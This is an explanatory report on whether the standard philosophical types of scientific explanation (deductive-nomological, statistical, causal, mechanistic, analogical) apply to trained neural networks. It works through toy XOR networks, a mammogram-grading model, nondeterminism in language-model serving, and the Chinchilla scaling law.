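# Whether the standard types of scientific explanation apply to deep neural networks

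## What a trained network is and what explaining it could mean

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets its numerical parameters. Such networks translate languages, look for tumours in scans, predict protein shapes and write chatbot replies. An engineer can print out every number inside a network but can seldom tell from them why it gave a particular output, so people call networks black boxes. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as structurally transparent, though their inner workings elude understanding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem.

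Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what it takes to explain something. On one view, to explain a fact is to derive it from a law. On others, it is to identify the fact's causes or the mechanism that produces it. Scientists also explain unfamiliar systems by comparing them to familiar ones. Researchers disagree about whether any of these kinds of explanation apply to trained networks. In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that four well-known accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do to any other phenomenon. Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that this thesis is either trivial or false.

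This report is about explaining the network itself. Scientists also use networks to study the world, which raises a separate problem. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart discusses whether a network that forecasts the weather helps anyone understand why the weather behaves as it does.

### Layers, weights and training

A network takes in a list of numbers and outputs a number or another list. For a picture, the input might be the brightness of each pixel, and the output might be a score for each animal the picture could show. The network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the incoming numbers, the output layer holds the result, and the hidden layers between them do most of the computation. A network's depth is its number of layers, and a layer's width is its number of units.

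Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max{0, z}). Without a nonlinear function like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The unit's output is called its activation. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input. From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

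Engineers choose the number of layers and units, but they do not choose the weights. In supervised learning, the kind of training that Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes as the model case, they start from a set of examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The weights begin at random values. A formula measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and a method named gradient descent then changes each weight a little in whichever direction reduces that error. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Poole and Mackworth, gives the rule: each weight changes in proportion to minus the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. In symbols,

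w ← w − η · ∂error/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure runs through the examples in small batches, often many times over. Engineers then try the network on examples that they kept out of the training. If it does well on those too, it generalises.

### Two networks small enough to read

This report tests every type of explanation on two toy networks. Both compute the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A staircase lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom behaves this way.

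No single weighted sum of the inputs can get all four cases right. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the sixth chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that a linear model fitted to these cases ends up with both input weights at zero, so it outputs one half whatever the input. One hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough to get all four right, and more than one set of weights works.

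Network A, which is the textbook's own solution, computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Network B computes

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden units | A: output | B: hidden units | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

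Network A works by counting. Its first hidden unit adds the inputs. The second stays at zero until the total passes 1, then subtracts twice the excess, which brings the output back to 0 when both inputs are 1. Network B instead compares the inputs. One of its hidden units measures how far x1 exceeds x2, the other measures how far x2 exceeds x1, and their sum is |x1 − x2|.

XOR is defined only on the four binary inputs, and on those the two networks give the same outputs. They differ on (0.5, 0.5), the input in the last row of the table. Network A outputs 1 because this input has the same total as (1, 0) and so produces the same hidden activations. Network B outputs 0 because the two values are equal, as they are in (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we plot the inputs as points in a square with the four binary cases at its corners, the networks agree everywhere along the edges, and A's output is higher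 than B's at every point inside, with the largest gap at the center.

Network A can also illustrate gradient descent. Suppose training has found the right value for all of A's numbers except one, and the weight that should be −2 is still −1. On the input (1, 1) the hidden activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The right answer is 0, so the squared error is 1. Its derivative with respect to this weight is twice the overshoot times the activation that the weight multiplies, which is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2 to −1.2 and the output drops to 0.8. Further steps move the weight towards −2. The other three examples don't affect this weight, because the second hidden unit's activation is zero for all of them.

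In a real training run, all nine weights of such a network change at the same time, and their final values depend on their starting values. According to the textbook, gradient descent would not usually find clean whole numbers like these.

### Which fact wants explaining

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Someone who says "explain this network" has not yet specified an explanandum, because they could be asking any of at least three questions.

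The narrowest question is about a single output, such as why Network A gave 0 for the input (1, 1) or why the bank's model turned down a particular applicant. Much of the practical demand for explanation comes from people asking this kind of question about their own case.

One can also ask a broader question about a network's general ability, such as how network A gets all four XOR cases right, or how a large network tells cats from dogs or adds numbers. Páez argues that the standard philosophical accounts have difficulty here because they were built for particular facts and events, whereas a whole model, with its endless supply of input-output pairs, is more like a law. That seems too quick as a reading of the tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that Hempel and Oppenheim, who started the modern debate in 1948,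 meant their model to cover general regularities as well, such as why light obeys the law of refraction. But Páez can quote them conceding that explaining laws posed problems they could not yet solve.

One can also ask why training produced this network and not another. Networks A and B both have zero error on the four XOR examples, so the examples alone don't determine which of them training will reach. An answer must also include the starting weights and how the training procedure changes them. More generally, one can ask why gradient descent finds good weights when it could get stuck at poor ones, and why the resulting networks generalise. Räz classes answers to these questions as "theoretical explanations". Many networks have far more adjustable weights than their training examples seem to require. They mostly still generalise, although one would expect them to fit those examples closely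 and fail on new ones. In 2024, Räz found several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer.

He also recommends stating, along with the explanandum, which parts of the system the explanans may draw on. One can explain an output from the trained weights alone or from the weights and the training together. Separating the explanandum from the explanans clears up a common mistake about people like the rejected loan applicant. Even if they have no interest in the model's inner workings for their own sake, a good answer to their question may still have to draw on those workings.

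Which facts explain a decision also depends on the contrast a person has in mind. An applicant who asks a bank "Why did I get a no?" may want to know why this model rejected the application rather than approving it, and then the useful facts concern what the applicant would have to change. The applicant may instead want to know why the bank used this model rather than another that would have approved the application. Facts that answer the first question may be irrelevant to the second.

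### Kinds of opacity

A patient reader can understand networks A and B completely, but not large networks. The computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, in general, how its weights resulted from its training data.

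To find the source of each, Søgaard takes a model that everybody regards as readable, adds one suspect property, and checks whether the model is still readable. A small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is readable, but no one can follow a tree with a million nested questions, so size alone is enough for inference-opacity. Nonlinearity, another common suspect, is not enough, because a small tree is already nonlinear and still clear. A single ReLU is also nonlinear, and it is no harder to grasp than a tax that starts above a threshold.

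Training-opacity also comes from training in small batches, where the final weights depend on the order of the examples and nobody records that order. Even a network with two weights can be training-opaque. Network A shows how different the two conditions are. Anyone can see how it computes XOR, but nobody can tell from its numbers whether they came from gradient descent, a textbook author working by hand, or a random draw before any training.

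Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. He offers this as a bold empirical hypothesis and does not prove that size is the only source of this opacity. If he is right, the way to remove it is to replace the network with a smaller model that approximates it, but the smaller the model, the less faithful it tends to be. Engineers can prune some networks to a twentieth of their size with little loss of performance, though a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

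The philosopher Florian Boge instead distinguishes ignorance of how a network works, above all of how training shapes the function it computes, from ignorance of what it has picked up about the world. He argues that the two are independent because researchers can address either one without addressing the other. In his example of the second, from particle physics, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek had a network that told traces of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary background events. They reweighted the data to remove the information about one physical quantity at a time, such as the particle's mass, and measured how much worse the network became. In one version of the task, removing the mass information was enough to destroy the network's ability to discriminate. The physicists thus learned a good deal about what the network had relied on without studying how its weights developed.

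The same gap exists in a network as small as Network A. A reader who knows all nine of its weights knows how it works but cannot tell from them whether x1 and x2 stand for switches on a staircase or for the truth of two sentences.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to all talk of black boxes. They argue that people designed and built these systems, so people know their mechanistic structure and what they are for, and that saying otherwise is inappropriate at best. They are right about the architecture and the training procedure, which engineers wrote down. Their objection has less force against opacity in Søgaard's sense, because gradient descent set the weights and no engineer decided what any particular weight should do. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that scientists can know all the parameters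 of a network and still not understand its dynamics, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features people recognise in the data.

### Four types of explanation

An accurate description of something need not explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an entry in a bird guide, which can be right in every detail without explaining why the species develops or behaves as it does. A full list of a network's weights is equally accurate, but whether it explains anything depends on what counts as an explanation.

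Subsumption explains a fact by placing it under a general law. For example, a sample of gas expanded because somebody heated it at constant pressure, and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Hempel and Oppenheim described a strict form of this, called deductive-nomological (DN) explanation. The explanandum (the statement of what is to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). Every sentence of the explanans must be true, and at least one must be a law that the deduction needs. A generalisation that merely happens to be true is not enough. In Hempel's example, all the members of a school board were bald in 1964, but membership of the board does not explain anyone's baldness. Philosophers have never settled exactly what distinguishes a law from such an accidental truth, which will be a problem when the supposed law is a set of weights.

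An inductive-statistical (IS) explanation uses a law that gives only a probability. For example, Jones recovered from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin, and most people who take penicillin for that infection recover. The law and the facts do not make his recovery certain, but they give reason to expect it. Hempel required the probability to be high, so if fewer than half of such patients recovered, the penicillin law would not explain Jones's recovery. Erasmus and colleagues state the condition more loosely. They explain a patient's breast cancer by a mutated *BRCA1* gene, and they speak of a higher probability rather than a high one.

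Causal explanation cites what brought the fact about. For example, the dinosaurs died out because an asteroid struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous period. This explanation mentions no law, though Hempel thought that one must lie behind it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a causal claim true. Wesley Salmon thought causation was at its core physical, consisting of processes that carry their structure through space and time and collisions between them that alter it. Noise-cancelling headphones fit this account well, since they mix incoming sound with a second wave of inverted phase. James Woodward's account is based on what would have been different if the cause had been different. An experimenter can test this by switching off the second wave, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the noise comes back. Setting a variable to a chosen value in this way and observing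 the result is called an intervention. Interventions are hard to arrange for asteroids but very easy for networks, because changing an input or an activation takes a line of code.

A mechanistic explanation names the parts that produce a behaviour, says what each part does, and shows how they fit together, without gaps. The textbook account of how cells make proteins is an example. It lists the parts (ribosomes, messenger RNA, and the transfer molecules that bring the amino acids) and describes what they do, from when the messenger RNA binds to the ribosome to when the ribosome releases the finished protein. Causes and mechanisms overlap, but a person can know a cause without knowing the mechanism. For example, anyone can find out that changing x1 from 1 to 0 while x2 stays at 0 switches the output of both toy networks from 1 to 0 without looking inside either network. But they would have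 to examine the parts to learn that A counts and B compares.

Analogical explanation likens a system to one that people already understand. Physics students often learn how charge oscillates in an electrical circuit by thinking of a weight bouncing on a spring. The comparison works because the same equation governs both, with the circuit's resistance corresponding to friction. Its limits are also easy to see, since nothing in the circuit moves up and down. It can be much harder to tell how far a looser analogy holds, and much of the talk about neural networks, including the word "neural", relies on loose analogies.

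There is no official list of types of explanation, and other writers divide them differently. Erasmus and colleagues work with four accounts: DN, IS, Salmon's causal-mechanical account, and the "new mechanist" account, which deals with parts and their activities. These cover subsumption, causes and mechanisms, but not analogy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat causal and mechanistic explanation as a single type. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) has a longer list that includes functionalist and statistical-relevance explanations, and also discusses the unificationist view that explaining means bringing many facts under one common pattern. Beisbart also lists unification alongside laws, causes and mechanisms. Unification is close enough to subsumption that most of what holds for laws in the following sections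 applies to it too.

On any of these lists, having an explanation differs from understanding it. Erasmus and colleagues rely heavily on this distinction. In their view, an explanation that grows to a billion premises is still an explanation, even though nobody can understand it. According to Beisbart, a person who understands why something happened must have a broadly correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to work with it, for example by inferring what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.

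## Deducing one output from a network's weights and input

A DN explanation is an argument that has the explanandum as its conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, illustrate it with a mercury thermometer. When somebody puts the thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms up too, and because it expands much more than glass does, it rises. Some premises of this argument state particular conditions, for example that the tube is glass and that it is now in hot water. The rest are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The pattern looks like this:

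C1, C2, …, Ck (particular conditions)

L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

therefore E (the explanandum)

Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanation to be a valid deduction from true premises, including a law that the deduction needs. The premises must also have empirical content, which means that observation or experiment could test them, at least in principle. They must be true, not just strongly supported, because otherwise an explanation could be correct one year and incorrect the next, when new evidence came in. Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that explanation and prediction share the same logic, so anyone who had the premises beforehand could have predicted E.

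### Network A's output, line by line

Take as the explanandum that Network A gives 0 for the input (1, 1).

| Line | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ReLU unit outputs max{0, z}, where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias | law |
| 2 | A linear unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias | law |
| 3 | A's first hidden unit is a ReLU unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias 0 | condition |
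| 4 | A's second hidden unit is a ReLU unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 | condition |
| 5 | A's output unit is linear, with weights 1 and −2 and bias 0 | condition |
| 6 | The input is (1, 1) | condition |
| 7 | The first hidden unit outputs max{0, 1 + 1 + 0} = 2 | from 1, 3, 6 |
| 8 | The second hidden unit outputs max{0, 1 + 1 − 1} = 1 | from 1, 4, 6 |
| 9 | The network outputs 1·2 + (−2)·1 + 0 = 0 | from 2, 5, 7, 8 |

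The deduction is valid and its premises are true. It also needs lines 1 and 2, since the weights alone don't determine how a unit uses them. Network B's output for the same input follows from the same two laws and different conditions.

### A model that grades mammograms

Erasmus and colleagues apply this pattern to a working medical system, which the radiologist Constance Lehman and her co-workers described in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*. The system grades breast density, a risk factor for cancer, as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. Its network, a ResNet-18, has 17 convolutional layers, which pass small grids of weights across the image, followed by one fully connected layer.

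The dataset held 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. Lehman's team trained the network on 41,479 of them and tested it on another 8,677 (Erasmus and colleagues give 8,977). The network's grade matched the radiologist's original grade for 77% of the test images, and its classification of the tissue as dense or not dense matched for 87%. In later clinical use at Massachusetts General Hospital, these rates were 90% and 94%.

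To explain why the network put a particular image in a particular class, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection, the architecture, and the numbers that encode the image. They would add the rule that the network assigns an image to the class it scores as most probable, and then derive the class. They also include the output value as a premise, but it should be left out, because no laws are needed to derive a conclusion that is already assumed. The other premises are enough to derive the value.

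Written out in full, this deduction would be the table above with millions of lines, and Erasmus and colleagues would still count it as an explanation. They call the principle that adding complexity to an explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable the indefeasibility thesis. If a fact follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when we replace that law with a hundred laws that jointly entail it. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals and that somebody has brought a magnet close. An explanation that uses the ball's distance from the magnet, the friction of the table and the equations for magnetic force is harder to follow, but it is just as much a DN explanation. On this view, there is no trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability, though a more accurate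 network may be harder to understand.

The thesis is correct for deductions, because a deduction's validity doesn't depend on its length. Critics have to reject the standard itself. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. A derivation that goes through every weight compresses nothing, because it repeats the network's own computation. Erasmus and colleagues would reply that compression makes an explanation better but isn't required for something to be an explanation.

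Páez argues that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever states produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them. Erasmus and colleagues agree that this reading would be irrelevant, and say they mean explanations that scientists can write down. Páez therefore has to show that nobody can write down a true explanation that meets Hempel's conditions. Most of his objections are to either the laws or the truth of the premises.

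### Whether the deduction contains a law

Hempel required laws to be general, so a sentence that only sums up a finite number of particular facts is not a law. Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a sentence, because it lists the weight of each connection. His objection is correct against the wording of Erasmus and colleagues, who count the weights among their "law-like" premises.

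Listing the weights as conditions, as the table does, easily repairs their account. Hempel and Oppenheim similarly explain Galileo's law of falling bodies by deriving it from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. The explanation needs the Earth's mass, which is a particular fact rather than a law.

The formula for a whole network may even qualify as what Hempel and Oppenheim call a "derivative" law, which can mention a particular object but follows from more general laws. Their example is a general statement about how bodies fall on the Moon. They contrast it with "Every apple in this basket is red", said of a basket that happens to contain only red apples. That statement is true and has the form of a generalisation, but it doesn't explain why any one of the apples is red. Network A's formula is more like the statement about the Moon, because it covers inputs that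 nobody has ever tried and follows from the general rule for units once we put in A's weights. Páez compares a whole model to a law, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a trained model has nothing general about it.

All this assumes that the rule for units is a law, which is doubtful because a ReLU unit outputs max{0, z} by definition. Hempel and Oppenheim count generalisations that are true by definition, such as "A rose is a rose", as lawlike, but they require the laws in an explanation, taken together, to have factual content. Lines 1 and 2 of the table have none. If Network A is just a mathematical function, then its output of 0 at (1, 1) is an arithmetical fact that no experiment could overturn, and deriving it is a calculation rather than a DN explanation.

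The explanandum becomes an empirical fact when it concerns a machine, for example that a certain laptop running Network A printed 0. Deriving that fact requires the further premise that computers of this type, when they run this code without a fault, produce the values the code specifies. This premise is general and could be false, and engineers test it all the time. It also has exceptions and concerns manufactured objects, so it is very different from Newton's laws. Mendel's law of segregation also has exceptions, yet biologists use it widely in evolutionary models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Some philosophers call such generalisations laws, while others say that they explain without being laws. Anyone who accepts Mendel's law in a DN explanation has little reason to exclude the premise about computers. The arithmetic rule shared by all such networks can then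 be part of the law, but not all of it.

Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, offers another argument against DN explanations of neural networks. A network learns its function from examples, so there is no falsifiable theory behind it from which to deduce anything. This is true of the animals in an image classifier's pictures, since the classifier does not contain a zoologist's theory of tigers. But explaining why the network output "tiger" requires only a theory of how the network computes.

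Páez also objects that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the features of the input. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one input depends on all the others. In Network A, for example, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is 1. The output can still be deduced from the weights and input. Páez's objection concerns the difficulty of understanding a large network, which Erasmus and colleagues already concede.

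### Whether anyone can know that the premises are true

Páez also objects that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the weights or tell whether a proposed explanation is true. But developers can read the weights, which are stored as numbers in a file that the program loads to run the network. They can also record each hidden unit's activation as the program runs. Patients and customers usually can't do either, because many companies keep their models secret. The objection holds for them, but only until the company publishes the file.

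Páez then appeals to identifiability. The textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, which he quotes, calls a model identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks generally are not identifiable. For example, Network A's outputs all stay the same if we swap its two hidden units, along with all their weights, or if we double the weights going into the first hidden unit and halve the weight coming out of it. No amount of data could distinguish these versions. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of many equivalent models produced a given output.

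Non-identifiability means that the training data don't determine the weights. This doesn't prevent someone from explaining an output, because they can start from the weights themselves. Non-identifiability does matter to an outsider who tries to reconstruct a secret network from its outputs, and to anyone who asks why training ended at one set of weights and not another.

Deployed language models pose a more serious problem for the truth requirement. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every token it could write next. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the weights and the prompt don't fix the answer, because the same prompt can lead to different tokens depending on whether the server processes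 it alone or in a batch with other people's requests.

Rounding can make the same weights and input produce different outputs. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how this affects language models. To save time, servers group requests that arrive together, and the size of the group affects how the chips split up their additions. The tokens' scores therefore differ slightly from run to run. If the two highest scores are almost equal, the difference can change which token is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

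None of this involves chance in the computation itself. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still give a different result in another. A DN explanation of the output is therefore still possible, but its conditions must include the batch and the order of the additions. Unless the operator recorded these, nobody can supply them afterwards. Páez's worry about premises that no one can check is justified here, though it applies to the rounding and not to the weights.

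A derivation in exact arithmetic still gives the right token, regardless of the batch, when the winning token leads by more than rounding could shift the scores. Engineers can also prevent the batch from affecting the results, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that server software has begun to adopt routines from the company Thinking Machines Lab that do this.

### Statistical explanations

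At temperatures above zero the program draws the next token at random, and tokens with higher scores have a better chance. A deduction from the weights and the prompt can then reach the probabilities but not the token. This is the kind of case for which Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, worked out the IS model. Its simplest form is:

Almost all F are G

x is F

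which makes it highly probable that x is G

If a network gives a token a probability of 0.97 and the program draws it, the draw has an IS explanation, but a draw of a token with a probability of 0.02 has none, because Hempel requires a high probability. A medical example suggests that this requirement is too strict. Salmon (1989) recalls in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and in only about a quarter of them. The syphilis explains the paresis despite this low probability.

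Hempel found a deeper problem, which he called ambiguity. In one example, an urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and 999 other urns hold only black balls. Somebody selects an urn by drawing a numbered ticket, gets the first urn, and takes a white ball from it. The probability of this result was 0.99 given that the first urn was selected, but below 0.001 for the two-step procedure as a whole. The same event is therefore almost certain or almost impossible, depending on which true premises are used. To avoid this, Hempel adopted a requirement of total evidence, under which the explanans must take account of all relevant knowledge.

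An inductive-statistical (IS) explanation must include all the relevant evidence, so this type of explanation is of little use for single outputs of a deterministic network. When a network grades a mammogram, the relevant evidence includes the network's weights and the image. Once we include those, the probability of the grade becomes 1 or 0, and the explanation becomes a deductive-nomological (DN) one.

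Erasmus and colleagues therefore use the IS model to explain the network's accuracy instead. They treat details of the training process as the statistical laws and facts about the mammograms as the conditions. Together, these explain the accuracy if they make it probable that the outputs are accurate.

Páez objects that Hempel meant to explain individual events, not accuracy rates. This is not quite fair, because Hempel also considers a case in which each patient's 75% chance of recovery explains why close to 75% of a large group recovered. Páez's stronger objection is that it is unclear how details of training could be laws. It is a particular fact that Lehman's team trained on 41,479 mammograms. A law would have to specify what accuracy networks usually reach when people train them in this way on data of this kind, and Erasmus and colleagues don't state one.

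Their explanation also leaves out a factor unrelated to training, the network's probable influence on the radiologists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with radiologists, which rose from 77% in testing to 90% in the clinic. According to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, the clinic's radiologists saw the network's grade before accepting or rejecting it. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) compared gradings from before and after the network's introduction. The odds that a mammogram would be graded dense fell by 7% and 19% at the two sites that used the network, and rose by 13% at a third site that never used it.

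In a fairer comparison, five radiologists graded 500 of the test images without seeing the network's grades. MIT News reports the results as kappa scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The network scored 0.78 against the consensus of the five, 0.67 against the original gradings and 0.85 in the clinic. Radiologists also differ a great deal from one another. *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* cites a large study in which the share of mammograms rated dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5% across readers. An explanation of the 94% figure that mentions only the training and the images fails Hempel's requirement of total evidence.

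Páez's last objection is that an IS explanation of a single output merely restates the model's reliability. On his view, saying that a reliable cat detector is very likely to label a picture of a cat "cat" adds nothing to what we already knew about the detector. He is right that this doesn't show how the network arrived at its answer. But the premise that the picture shows a cat helps explain the output, because a reliable detector would probably have given another answer for a picture of a dog. The law about penicillin doesn't describe a mechanism either, and a doctor can use it without knowing how the drug kills bacteria.

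Mistakes are a bigger problem for explanations that rely on the network's general reliability. On the test images, the network disagreed with the radiologist 13% of the time about whether tissue was dense. The network's reliability makes each disagreement improbable, so that reliability can't explain any of them. A deduction from the weights explains a wrong answer in the same way as a right one.

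Erasmus and colleagues extend the indefeasibility thesis to IS explanations. They say new facts may raise or lower the probability of the explanandum, but the link between explanans and explanandum remains inductive. This conflicts with their own account of the *BRCA1* gene, on which the mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it made cancer less likely. Similarly, if Jones's doctors learn that his strain of streptococcus resists penicillin, the penicillin no longer explains his recovery. Adding true premises can undermine an IS explanation but cannot make a valid deduction invalid, so the thesis holds only for deductive explanations.

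### What a valid deduction can still lack

A flawless deduction may fail to explain its conclusion. In an example that Salmon credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, the sun shines on a flagpole. From the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow, and this deduction explains the length. But we can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of its shadow. The second deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet no one thinks that a shadow explains why a pole is as tall as it is.

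We can make similar deductions about Network A. Suppose both inputs are binary, x1 is 1 and the output is 0. Then x2 must be 1. If the inputs represent the switches on a staircase, we have validly deduced the position of the second switch, but the network's output is not the reason someone put the switch in that position.

Salmon also describes a barometer whose reading drops before a storm. With a law connecting the two, we can predict the storm from the barometer, but the barometer does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions produce both. Similarly, Network A's weights ensure that whenever the first hidden unit outputs 2, the second outputs 1, but the two units are not connected to each other and both respond to the same inputs.

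Irrelevant premises cause a different kind of failure. A man casts a spell on some table salt and drops it in water, and it dissolves. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the result follows from a true generalisation, but the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues discuss this case and say that a DN explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but still a DN explanation. They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way the spell is.

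Network A shows that a derivation can include irrelevant information. For the input (1, 0), three of its six connection weights could have any value without changing the output. Two of them multiply x2, which is 0, and the third multiplies the activation of the second hidden unit, which is also 0. The full derivation still lists all three, and the requirement that the laws be indispensable doesn't remove them because it applies only to laws. Salmon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations." A reader can quickly find the irrelevant weights in a network this small, but a radiologist who asked why the ResNet-18 graded one mammogram as dense would receive millions of numbers, with no indication of which ones affected the grade.

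## Laws that cover many networks

The deduction for Network A used a general rule about units, but everything specific to A came from its list of weights. A law about networks as a class would replace that list with a few properties that many networks share, such as depth or size. It should also hold for networks that nobody has built yet, and people should be able to state its limits in advance.

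### Why XOR needs a hidden layer

Take any network that goes straight from two inputs to one output. It computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and it may then pass z through a fixed function. On the four binary inputs, z has these values:

z(0, 0) = b

z(1, 0) = w1 + b

z(0, 1) = w2 + b

z(1, 1) = w1 + w2 + b

For any weights, z(0, 0) + z(1, 1) equals z(1, 0) + z(0, 1), because both sums are w1 + w2 + 2b. If the network outputs z itself, it can't compute XOR, which requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2.

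Adding a ReLU or a threshold at the output doesn't help. These functions never decrease, so the network can output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for the other two inputs only if z is higher on (1, 0) and (0, 1) than on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Then z(1, 0) + z(0, 1) would be larger than z(0, 0) + z(1, 1), but the two sums are equal. The same argument excludes functions that never increase, but not functions that decrease and then increase, such as squaring. Without a hidden layer, a network can compute (x1 − x2)², which gives the right answer in all four cases.

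This is the best kind of generalisation we can make about networks, because it covers infinitely many settings of the weights and its limits are exact. If an engineer trains such a network for a week and it still gets a case wrong, the proof explains the failure and shows that neither more data nor a better training procedure would have prevented it. The proof also explains why Networks A and B both have a hidden layer, but not how either of them uses it.

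Hempel and Oppenheim would correctly object that a theorem isn't a law, because it has no factual content, but it still explains something. For example, nobody can arrange 13 coins in a full rectangle with several rows and several columns, because 13 is prime. That fact completely explains why every attempt fails, even though it isn't a law of nature.

### The Chinchilla formula

Most proposed laws about large networks come from measurement, not proof. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of data it trained on. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and his co-workers trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

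L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, averaged over all the tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the penalties for a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly those penalties shrink.

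Hoffmann's group also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The table shows Chinchilla's loss as calculated from the group's own fit and from a later one in *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Term | Original fit | Later fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.0852 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.0815 |
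| B/D^β | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.1423 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss L | 1.9209 | 1.9739 |

A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They had noticed that the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow, since intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500. One of that group's lead authors later confirmed that this happened because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early.

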